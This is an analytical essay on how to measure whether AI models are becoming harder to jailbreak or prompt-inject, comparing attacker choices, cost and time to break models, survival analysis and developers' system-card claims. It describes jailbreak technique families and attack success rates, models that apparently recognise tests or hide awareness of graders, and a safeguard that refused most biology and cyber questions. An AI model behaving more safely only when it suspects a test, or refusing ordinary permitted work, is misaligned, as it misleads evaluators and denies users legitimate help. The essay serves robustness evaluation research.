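| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

Opus 4.6 had a failure rate of 2.9% against the GPT-5.4 attacker and 14.3% against the Opus attacker. Each figure comes from only 105 battles, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A newer attacker model can also lower the attack success rate. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker model may refuse to write some attacks. If a company trains its next model to refuse more often, testers who upgrade to it could get a weaker attacker and mistake the lower success rate for an improvement in the targets' robustness.

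Commercial attack tools can change between tests too. Anthropic describes one such tool, Shade, as continually improving at exploiting models. In a test where models operate a computer, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 with extended thinking succeeded 78.6% of the time after 200 attempts in a similar setting.

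These percentages are consistent with 0 and 11 failures in 14 scenarios, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new model could be weaker, the attacker stronger or the scenarios harder.

### Freeze the attacker, or test with both?

The simplest thing to hold constant is the attacker. Anthropic tested four models in a browser with one adaptive attacker, given 100 attempts per environment. The results separate improvements in the model from improvements in the safeguards around it. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% for Opus 4.5. Adding the latest safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 reduced its rate to 1.9%, about twice the reduction from switching to Opus 4.5 without safeguards.

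But a frozen attacker goes out of date. Developers can train against it, as Google DeepMind did with automated attacks on Gemini, and its success rate may eventually reach zero while newer attackers still succeed. As with reference models, an open-weight attacker is easier to freeze than a hosted one, but testers also have to save its instructions and search code.

Testers can instead run the old and new attackers against both targets, as in this invented example.

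| Attack success rate (invented figures) | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 60% |
| New model | 10% | 35% |

The new model is more robust than the old one against both attackers, even though the published score rose from 30% last year to 35% this year. But if real attackers have improved as much as the testers' attacker, users of the new model face a slightly higher risk than users of the old model did a year ago.

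Different attackers may produce different estimates of the size of an improvement, or even its direction. In the results from Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had a lower failure rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro against all three attackers, but the gap ranged from about 4 points to 16. When which model is safer depends on the attacker, testers should report that instead of averaging the results.

Another option is to publish two series, as RobustBench does. One would show each model's result against a frozen attacker, which measures progress against a known threat. The other would show each model's result against the best attacker available at the time, which is closer to current risk. But without extra runs, the second series still mixes changes in the models with changes in the attackers, and the first becomes less useful as the frozen attacker ages.

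Running both the old and new attackers on both the old and new models is best when testers have the resources. They usually already have results for the old attacker on the old model and the new attacker on the new model. If they can run only one more test, it should be the new attacker on the old model, so that they can compare both models against the same current attacker. Testers can't hold human attackers constant from one contest to the next, so each contest needs to include old models too.

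## Is the cost or time needed to break a model a better yardstick?

Testers can also measure how many hours or dollars it takes to find an attack that works. This year's results and last year's then at least share a unit, even if the attacks have nothing in common.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow the idea of a work factor from older branches of computer security, where it means the amount of computation an attacker needs to breach a system. They give the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If the attacker is allowed ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%, even though the second took ten times as many attempts to break. The difference matters because an attacker may give up if breaking a model costs more than the result is worth.

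### What does a jailbreak cost?

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, reports the cost of breaking four leading models. Of the 67 techniques that Timm and colleagues collected, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document, and 21 support it, for example with a persona. Another 17 transform the content, and the other 6 are follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together by hand.

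The test had three stages to save money. Each attack was first tried on eight harmful requests in each of five areas of misuse. If it worked on at least half the requests in an area, it was tried on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, on the full set of 72. An attack that reached the 75% threshold on the full set counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
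|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The first two costs are the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Gemini's cost per jailbreak is 4.8 times Grok's, partly because FAR.AI found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok and partly because testing Gemini cost more. If a developer halved what it charges for a model, breaking the model would cost half as much even though its safeguards hadn't changed.

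*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every area. The technical report doesn't support this, because an attack counted if it reached the threshold in just one area, and none reached it in biology on Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which developers should block known or easily found versions of these attacks with defences that other companies already use. A model that fails lacks the best available protection, but a pass isn't evidence that the model is secure. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks improve. Stronger techniques would lower the price of breaking every vulnerable model, so prices from different versions of the standard won't be directly comparable.

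### Estimating the cost of the first jailbreak

A real attacker may need only one universal jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who tries candidate attacks in random order. The attacker makes eight attempts with each candidate and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Candidates that pass this screen get a full test of 103 attempts, including the first eight. That is enough to usually distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%. The estimate is then:

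cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and 4% pass both the screen and the full test. The attacker makes 8 attempts to screen each candidate and 95 more on each one that passes, for an average of 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. The attacker tries an average of 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 candidates to find one that works. Without the redundancy factor, the search costs $0.05 × 17.5 × 25, or about $22.

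The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful attacks are close variants, on the reasoning that ten different jailbreaks reveal more weaknesses than ten versions of one. However, if the same share of candidates works in both cases, an attacker who picks at random will find a working one equally quickly. The factor therefore reflects the number of separate weaknesses in a model more than the attacker's cost.

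The two methods can give very different results. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24 and the estimate for the first jailbreak is $206. Of the four areas in which FAR.AI found any jailbreaks of Grok, cyber is the cheapest by the simple average but the most expensive by the first-jailbreak estimate. The second method gives less weight to attacks that barely reach the threshold and to close variants, and either could explain the reversal.

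Timm and colleagues also varied the settings of the second method, such as the length of the screen. The dollar figures changed, but Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and Claude and GPT cost much more to break than either, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar figures.

### What do 1,000 failed attacks show?

A model that resists all 1,000 random attacks may still be vulnerable to some of the millions that FAR.AI didn't try. If a fraction p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 independent draws all fail is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

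p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

Since there are more than 100 million combinations, 0.3% of them is more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI spread its draws evenly over the 23 techniques that carry the request, so each technique got only about 43 draws. If all 43 attacks built on one technique fail, almost 7% of the combinations using that technique could still work.

At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would need about 334 candidates on average. FAR.AI bases its figure of $14,200 on this average. Timm and colleagues describe the figure as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists, but it is a lower limit on the average cost. At that rate, an attacker would still have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding within the first 100 candidates and could spend far less.

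The $14,200 limit may also be too high for an attacker who screens candidates first. Screening cut the estimate for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102, but FAR.AI gives the same limit with and without it. Screening should save even more against a model that resists nearly everything, because most candidates would get 8 attempts instead of 103. If almost no candidates passed the screen, the same formula would give a limit of about $1,100. That is still above every price FAR.AI estimated for Grok and Gemini by this method, so the ranking wouldn't change, but the cost gap would shrink from hundredfold to about tenfold.

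FAR.AI also gives the $14,200 limit for Grok and Gemini in biology, where it found no universal jailbreaks on either. Because the limit is the same for these models, it can't show which is harder to break. It also covers only random combinations of these techniques and leaves out adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI considers particularly effective against the most robust models.

Judge errors may explain some of the zeros. In a check against human labels, FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks. If it missed the same share in the main test, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. In biology the judge missed a third, so at that rate such an attack would score about 67%, below the threshold. The judge probably misses fewer of the clearest successes, since ten expert-guided attacks did reach the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3.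 But Grok 4.5 and Gemini may still be less secure in biology than their zeros suggest.

### Did the newer models improve?

FAR.AI also tested three earlier models with the same attacks and judge, so its comparisons of successive models are fairly direct. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on the newer model. A single average price for each model would have hidden the improvement in biology.

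The company's servers blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests to Grok 4.5 before the model could answer, but none of the plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks. A filter aimed at biology would fit this pattern.

FAR.AI's results don't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became more robust. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, or for the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models could be much more robust, about the same or somewhat worse. Opus 4.8 did have room to improve, since an adaptive search in another study broke it on 11.5% of harmful requests. To track the strongest models, FAR.AI would need a search that sometimes succeeds against them.

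### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Both attacks targeted biological misuse and got the models to comply at similar rates.

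This is good evidence that the second system was harder to break, but it's weaker evidence of a trend. AISI doesn't name the systems or say whether one company made both. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies reports that some recent models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours, depending on the company. Comparing models from two companies could therefore produce a tenfold difference without any progress over time.

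AISI chose one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse, and found much less progress in other areas and on open-weight models. It found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, including the second one, and *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) still reported major safety gaps in all of them.

Luck could also have affected the ratio. Suppose that each time comes from a single search and that a tester is equally likely to succeed in any minute. If two systems are equally robust, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is:

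1 ÷ (1 + r)

For r = 42, which is seven hours divided by ten minutes, the chance is about 2%, so the two systems are unlikely to have been equally robust. But under the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to more than 1,600. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since looking up a known attack depends less on chance. Still, "40 times" is much less precise than it sounds. Estimating the ratio to within a factor of two would take about 16 successful searches on each system.

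### Whose hours, and which dollars?

The skill that goes into an hour of expert time can vary. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and notes that AISI's attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defences improve. The experts may have been more skilled when they spent seven hours on the second system than when they broke the first, in which case the 40-fold figure understates how much the defences improved.

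Attacks guided by an expert succeeded far more often than random ones in FAR.AI's tests. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Random attacks worked 3.5 times as often on Grok as on Gemini, but expert-guided attacks worked only 1.7 times as often, so the size of the gap between two models depends on the attacker. One red-teamer put together all the expert-guided attacks, and another expert might have produced a different gap.

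Tools also get better and cheaper. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Tools like this can reduce the expert hours needed to break a model even if its safeguards stay the same.

Once a jailbreak is public, breaking a model can take almost no time or money. AISI spent most of its ten minutes finding and applying an attack that someone else had already discovered. The same model might have taken hours to break before that attack became public. Testers who want to measure how hard it is to find a new attack should report separately whether a public one already works.

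Attackers can also do the expensive part of a search on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attacks on one open-weight model and reused them on another, where the attacks succeeded 15% of the time at a small fraction of the usual cost. A cheap attack that works occasionally may be enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure attacker effort in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs when it runs a model. This number doesn't change when chips become faster or companies cut their prices. For each attack, they estimate how many operations the attacker uses on average before half of the harmful requests have succeeded.

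But a larger model needs more computation for every response. Attacks based on simple templates took 2.8 times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests with Qwen2.5 7B as with the 0.5B version. Within ten attempts, they succeeded on 94% of the requests with the larger model and 99% with the smaller one, so much of the extra computation may come from the larger model's size rather than better safeguards. Outsiders also can't calculate the computation needed to break most commercial models, because companies rarely publish how large they are.

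Which of two models takes more computation to break can also depend on the attack. The table compares Qwen3-4B with a version of it that had extra safety training.

| Attack | Cost for Qwen3-4B (trillion operations) | Cost with extra safety training (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Fixed templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Search using the model's gradients | Never reached 50% | 189.0 |

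The extra training raised the cost of the first two attacks but made the gradient search easier. Reporting a lower overall cost to break the model would be accurate for an attacker who can use gradients, but not for one who can only send messages.

The cost of finding a jailbreak is also a poor measure of the harm it can do. A cheap jailbreak that reveals nothing useful may matter less than an expensive one that many people can reuse. FAR.AI didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate, and AISI points out that a compliant answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to rate jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

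### How should testers count unfinished searches?

If a tester stops after 20 hours without finding a jailbreak, the time needed to break the model is more than 20 hours, but nobody knows how much more. Leaving the search out would make the model look easier to break, because only the faster searches would count. Recording it as 20 hours would also underestimate the time.

Ehghaghi and colleagues record an infinite cost if an attack succeeds on fewer than half of the requests within ten attempts. One model got this result even though the attack succeeded on 42% of requests, and a few more attempts might well have produced a finite cost. The infinite value here means only that the search was too short to measure the cost.

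Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which treats these patients as right-censored, meaning that the researchers know only that each patient's survival time is longer than the time observed. The Kaplan–Meier method counts each patient for as long as the researchers followed them.

In an invented example, five testers each search for a universal jailbreak in the same model. Three succeed, after 2, 5 and 9 hours. The other two stop without success, after 4 and 12 hours.

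| Hours | Testers still searching just before | What happens | Estimated chance that the model is still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | One succeeds | 4/5 = 80% |
| 4 | 4 | One stops | 80% |
| 5 | 3 | One succeeds | 80% × 2/3 ≈ 53% |
| 9 | 2 | One succeeds | 53% × 1/2 ≈ 27% |
| 12 | 1 | One stops | 27% |

The tester who stops after 4 hours counts as still searching at 2 hours but not at 5. The estimated chance that the model is still unbroken first falls below 50% at 9 hours, so that is the median time to break it. The three successful searches averaged only 5.3 hours.

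This method assumes that testers stop for reasons unrelated to how close they were to success. That's reasonable if a contract ended or the money ran out. But if testers give up because the model seems unbreakable, the method will make the model look weaker than it is. To avoid this, testers should set a time limit in advance and keep going until they reach it.

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) applied survival analysis to automated attacks on AI agents. Their attacker could try up to ten strategies per harmful task, with up to ten messages each, and stopped at its first complete success. They treated tasks still unbroken after ten strategies as right-censored. Because every unfinished search had the same limit, the Kaplan–Meier curve is just the share of tasks broken so far. Survival analysis matters more with human testers, who may stop at different times.

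Talokar and colleagues summarise each curve by adding up the share of tasks broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. Suppose the attacker breaks half of the tasks on each of two models, with the first strategy on the first model but only with the tenth on the second. The totals are 10 × 0.5 = 5 and 0.5. Both models have an attack success rate of 50%, but the lower total shows that the second took much more effort to break.

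The analysis also includes a hazard ratio, which compares how likely the next strategy is to succeed in each of two conditions after all earlier ones have failed. For one agent, Qwen3-Next, this chance was 0.44 to 0.74 times as high in Telugu as in English (95% confidence interval). Testers could compare an old and a new model in the same way, even if some searches on both were unfinished. But a single hazard ratio assumes that the relative difficulty stays the same throughout the search, so it would be misleading if the new model resisted all the familiar attacks but then broke as easily as the old one.

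None of these methods can show what would happen beyond the longest search. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examines this problem using 10,000 random variations of each harmful prompt. As the number of attempts grows, the share of prompts still unbroken at first follows a smooth curve. Eventually, the share depends almost entirely on the single hardest prompt, and the curve changes shape. The paper finds that this change takes more attempts to appear in larger sets of prompts. Extending a curve beyond the tested number of attempts can therefore give a very inaccurate cost, even if the curve fits the data well.

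### Adjusting for cheaper attacks

Testers can correct for attacks getting faster by timing new attackers on an old reference model, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. In the example below, the attackers have better tools in the second year.

| Median hours to find a universal jailbreak (invented figures) | First year's attackers | Second year's attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 2 |
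| New model | not tested | 8 |

The first year's attackers took 10 hours to break the old model, and the second year's took 8 hours to break the new one, so the new model looks less robust. But the second year's attackers broke the old model in 2 hours, five times as fast as the first year's. If the tools speed up attacks on both models equally, the first year's attackers would have needed about 8 × 5 = 40 hours to break the new model, four times as long as they needed for the old one. Testers should publish the 8-hour result alongside the 40-hour estimate, because 8 hours is how long today's attackers need.

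The speed-up may differ between models. A tool designed for the best-defended systems might make attacks on a weak reference model five times as fast and attacks on a strong one 20 times as fast. The adjusted time for the new model would then be anywhere from 40 to 160 hours, depending on which speed-up is applied. The panel of reference models should therefore include some about as robust as the new one.

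The attackers also mustn't already know how to break the reference model. If its jailbreaks are public, they may break it in ten minutes, and testers applying the correction would attribute that speed to better tools rather than prior knowledge. Testers could keep successful attacks on the reference models secret and use attackers who haven't worked on those models before.

Dollar costs need a similar correction. FAR.AI could calculate the cost of breaking each model at one fixed price per token (a word or part of a word), as well as at the price an attacker would pay, so that a price cut wouldn't look like a loss of robustness. It could also use Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reference models and run each new set of techniques on them for as long as they remain available, since random search already finds jailbreaks on both. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would be poor references because the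 cost of breaking them is still unknown.

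## What evidence would show that models are getting safer?

"Models are getting safer" can mean at least four things, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A new model beats its predecessor on one suite | Both models' results on the same attacks, with the same judge, attempts and safeguards |
| A model resists any attacker within a stated budget | Fresh attacks on that model by several strong attackers who use the whole budget |
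| The leading models as a group are improving | Results for models chosen by the same rule each year, on one scale |
| Harm from misuse is falling | Records of actual harm, collected in the same way over time |

A new model can score better than its predecessor simply because testers developed the attacks against the predecessor. Even without that bias, the result covers only the attacks in the suite. Testing can disprove a claim that a model resists any attacker, but it can't prove one, because the claim also covers attacks that nobody has tried. Schneier on Security similarly says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that results are much better in specific cases.

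The best available evidence of this kind is a long, unsuccessful search for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 100 hours attacking the cyber safeguards of Opus 5. Its testers completed one harmful task with prompts specific to that task but found no new universal jailbreak. If their chance of finding one was the same every hour, this result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average search time as short as 33 hours, and a more skilled team might need less time.

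One robust model also doesn't make the leading models robust as a group, and the right way to measure the group's robustness depends on the type of attack. Someone who wants help with a crime can choose the weakest model that is capable enough, so one badly defended model can undo much of the benefit of the others' defenses. In a prompt injection, the victim has chosen the model, so an average weighted by how many people use each model is more informative.

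Finally, even if every leading model became harder to break, misuse could still do more harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × average harm per success

If the success rate halves while the number of attempts triples, there are 50% more successful attacks. The harm per successful attack can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol but is also the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Jailbreaks of Astra could therefore be rarer but more dangerous.

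Evidence that harm is falling would have to come from outside the laboratory, for example from fraud reports or investigations of cyberattacks. Investigators would need to know whether AI played a part. Better detection could also make recorded harm rise while actual harm fell. None of the claims examined below is based on such data.

### From two systems to "model generations"

The UK AI Security Institute's 40-fold finding covers only two systems and one heavily defended area, biological misuse. In its report, the institute warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse people measure.

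The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, left out most of these conditions. It says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours "between model generations", a "roughly 40-fold improvement", but doesn't mention biology or the number of systems. "Between model generations" also suggests a general trend, or at least a comparison between a model and its successor, whereas AISI says only that the two leading systems came out six months apart. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, then described the change as one from "previous tests" to several hours.

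The press release did say that every system remained vulnerable, that protection varied between companies, and that the report wasn't an assessment of real-world risk. But a reader would probably take the 40-fold figure as evidence about the leading models as a group. If the two systems came from different companies, the figure isn't even evidence that a new model beat its predecessor.

A slightly longer sentence would have been more accurate: "AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long to get one leading system to help with biological misuse as they needed with another released six months earlier."

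### What did two system cards hold constant?

Developers usually make the more modest claim that a new model beats its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust than its predecessors", and Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 against prompt injection in every setting it tested. Both companies reran the older model instead of reusing its old scores, which avoids the worst mistake. The table shows how well four of their tests controlled the other conditions.

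| Test | Attacks | Attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | One automated attacker, tuned on earlier models | 200 per scenario | Results with and without |
| Opus 5, browser | Attacks by professional testers in the same 129 environments | 10 per scenario | Results with and without |
| Astra, fixed jailbreaks | Same prompts, generated to break earlier GPT models | Fixed set of prompts | Off |
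| Astra, Gray Swan prompt injections | Same 1,810 saved attacks | 15 per scenario | On for Astra, not specified for Sol |

The main weakness is the source of the attacks. OpenAI says the older models' low scores on its fixed jailbreaks are expected, because attacker models generated the prompts to break earlier GPT models. Astra's lead over Sol on these prompts therefore probably overstates how much harder Astra is to attack. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. This helps show whether Astra can resist attacks unlike those it trained on, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

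OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, which it had not used in training, and Astra did better against them too. This is stronger evidence because these attackers could respond to Astra's own answers.

The improvement from Sol to Astra varies between OpenAI's prompt injection tests. On an internal test that uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's attacks, the failure rate within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The difference may arise partly because the first test counts single queries and the second counts 15 attempts, but OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, which could explain some of it. And if Sol ran without safeguards in Gray Swan's test, some of the threefold reduction is due to the safeguards rather than the model.

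In Anthropic's coding test, the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 looks much larger when measured by attempts than by scenarios. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, about a twelfth the rate. But the attacker broke Opus 4.8 at least once in 23 of the 40 scenarios and Opus 5 in 13, a reduction of less than half. The attempt success rate gives a lot of weight to scenarios that break repeatedly. If an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, the number of scenarios broken is closer to the actual risk.

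Anthropic tuned this attacker on "a previous set of models" that it doesn't name. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, the comparison favours Opus 5. Earlier cards also had results from a public contest in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the contest for Opus 5 wasn't ready when Anthropic published that model's card.

Neither company's figures for older models can safely be combined with figures from another card. OpenAI warns that its comparison values may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released. Anthropic's July card reported that attackers with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, which then had 1,130 attacks. OpenAI's September card reported 27.0% for the same model on 1,810 attacks.

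Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore come from different suites. If the newer suite raised the odds of a successful attack equally for both companies' models, Opus 5 would score about 3% on it. That would still be better than Astra's score, but the estimate is weak because only one shared model links the two suites.

VentureBeat reports that Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and gave improvements relative to earlier models, but no absolute attack success rates for different settings or numbers of attempts. This makes Google's claim harder to check, because a 50% relative improvement could mean that attack success fell from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

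### A better score on one test and a worse one on another

Opus 5 also did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on plain harmful requests. Without a system prompt, the share of responses that helped with the harm rose from 2.54% to 3.66%. The difference is larger than the margin of error, and Anthropic attributes it mainly to answers about illegal substances and disordered eating that gave too much detail. On the Claude website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the share rose less, from 1.21% to 1.46%.

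At the same time, Opus 5 refused fewer harmless requests, 0.09% compared with 0.35%. Refusing less often may have contributed to both changes. Anthropic reports that its later Mythos 5.1 also did somewhat worse on plain harmful requests than recent Claude models.

So a single card can support the headline that Claude became much safer, became slightly less safe or hardly changed, since each is accurate for some of the results. A developer that chooses the headline after seeing the scores can nearly always find an improvement.

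### Which models go into the average?

The results on Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks show how the choice of models can reverse a trend. Attackers with 15 attempts had a 5.5% chance of success against Opus 4.8 and a 20.8% chance against GPT-5.5, an average of 13.2%. Against their successors, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances were 2.0% and 20.0%, so the average fell to 11.0%. But OpenAI also released two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, against which the chances were 30.4% and 43.9%. Including them raises the new models' average to 24.1%, which makes the group seem to have become much less robust even though neither leading model got worse.

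About four-fifths of the fall to 11.0% came from Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so these results don't show that the leading companies were improving together. Astra's improvement two months later somewhat strengthens the case for a general trend. The fall in MLCommons's average resilience gap doesn't add to that case, because the models, attacks and judge all changed.

Whether a new model looks safer depends just as much on which older model it is compared with. In all three of Anthropic's tests with adaptive or professional attackers, Opus 4.8 was the least robust of the comparison models with extended thinking on. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time, about an eighth as often as on Opus 4.8. The rate for Sonnet 5, another earlier model, was 0.93%, a quarter of the rate for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 is a natural comparison because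 Opus 5 replaces it, but a customer who switches from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 may get a less robust browser agent.

### Is the model safer, or the product?

The Decoder reported that browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, and described this as near immunity in Anthropic's own software. That test used "auto mode", in which one set of filters looks for injected instructions and another blocks dangerous actions. Without these filters, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

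With auto mode on, Opus 4.8 had already failed only once in 1,290 attempts, so the protected product had almost no room to improve. The change to Opus 5 made little measurable difference for people who use the product with these safeguards, but a large one for companies that build their own agents on the bare model, because the model itself had improved a lot.

Filters can also change which model answers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which Fable 5's safeguards passed requests to Opus 4.8. A robustness score for "Fable 5" could therefore partly measure Opus 4.8's robustness, so testers should record which model produced each response.

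The same article shows how much useful work a safeguard can block. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on one benchmark for AI agents, and another tester, Vals AI, found that it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own test, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests, but that test used different questions and left out the extra safeguards on the deployed model. To find out whether a developer has made a model more robust by making it refuse unnecessarily, testers need to measure robustness and unnecessary refusals on the same system, with the same filters switched on.

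### What if the model recognises the test?

A model that behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is. If newer models are better at spotting tests, their scores could improve from one release to the next without any change in how they respond to real attacks. Models should recognise attacks, but scores become misleading when models react to clues that only a test contains, such as an invented company whose employees all have the same email address.

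Testers often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 5 mentioned being tested less often than several earlier Claude models, but it doesn't know why. Its researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found cases where Opus 5 seemed aware of a grader but didn't mention it. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information in its reasoning, and lists awareness of testing as a limitation of its alignment results. So if models mention tests less often, that is weak evidence that they notice them less often.

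A better check would use real tasks. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra to look for misaligned behaviour. Testers could hide injections in similar replayed tasks and compare the attack success rate with the rate in their usual scenarios. A much higher rate in the replayed tasks would be a reason to distrust the usual score.

### Do more capable models resist attacks better?

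Models might also become more robust because they become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies describes the relationship as positive but not dramatic, and attributes most of the recent gains in robustness to companies' investment in filters and safety training.

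The estimate is imprecise. Across all 22 models from the contest, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.65, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The contest data also date from spring 2025, and GPQA measures only one kind of capability.

More recent results are mixed on whether more capable models are more robust. Among the three GPT-5.6 models, the most capable one, Sol, was also the most robust on Gray Swan's benchmark. But in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time on Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, and only 0.93% of the time on the smaller Sonnet 5. AISI suggests that capability can even help an attacker, because a capable model may understand a request in a rare language or a code that the weaker model monitoring it can't read.

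In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general capability gains as safety progress. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, and argued that safety research should focus on properties that don't improve automatically as models get more capable. AISI's later result suggests that resistance to attacks is, at least in part, one of these properties.

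The argument is mainly about who deserves credit for an improvement. A user whose assistant ignores a malicious email is better protected, whatever the reason. But the cause matters for predicting how robust future models will be. If robustness depended mostly on capability, every developer's models would become harder to break as they improved. AISI's evidence suggests that it depends mostly on investment in safeguards, so a company that spends little on them could release a very capable model that is easy to jailbreak.

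### Designing a study that could show a trend

A study of the leading models as a group would start with a fixed panel, such as the best model from each of four companies, the predecessor of each, and two open-weight models. The testers would write down the rule for choosing models before the first round, and keep the old models in the panel when they add new ones.

Evaluators would test every model on a frozen attack suite and a refreshed one. If the attack success rate falls on the frozen suite but not on the refreshed one, the models have probably learned to resist old attacks without becoming much harder to break. If it falls on both, that is better evidence of general progress. The refreshed attacks should come from searches on several models, so that no single model is at a disadvantage.

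The testers would also develop new adaptive attacks against every model, old and new, with the same attacker, number of attempts and information about the safeguards for each. Human attackers shouldn't know which model they are attacking, and they should work on the models in random order because they get better with practice.

One judge would score all the stored responses, including those from earlier years, and people would label a sample from each model to measure its errors. The testers would run the same requests against each pair of models and calculate an interval for the difference. In an invented example with 300 harmful goals, attackers achieve 60 on the old model and 36 on the new one, or 20% and 12%. Suppose they achieve 40 goals only on the old model and 16 only on the new one. The standard error of the difference is then:

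√(40 + 16 − (40 − 16)² ÷ 300) ÷ 300 ≈ 2.5 percentage points

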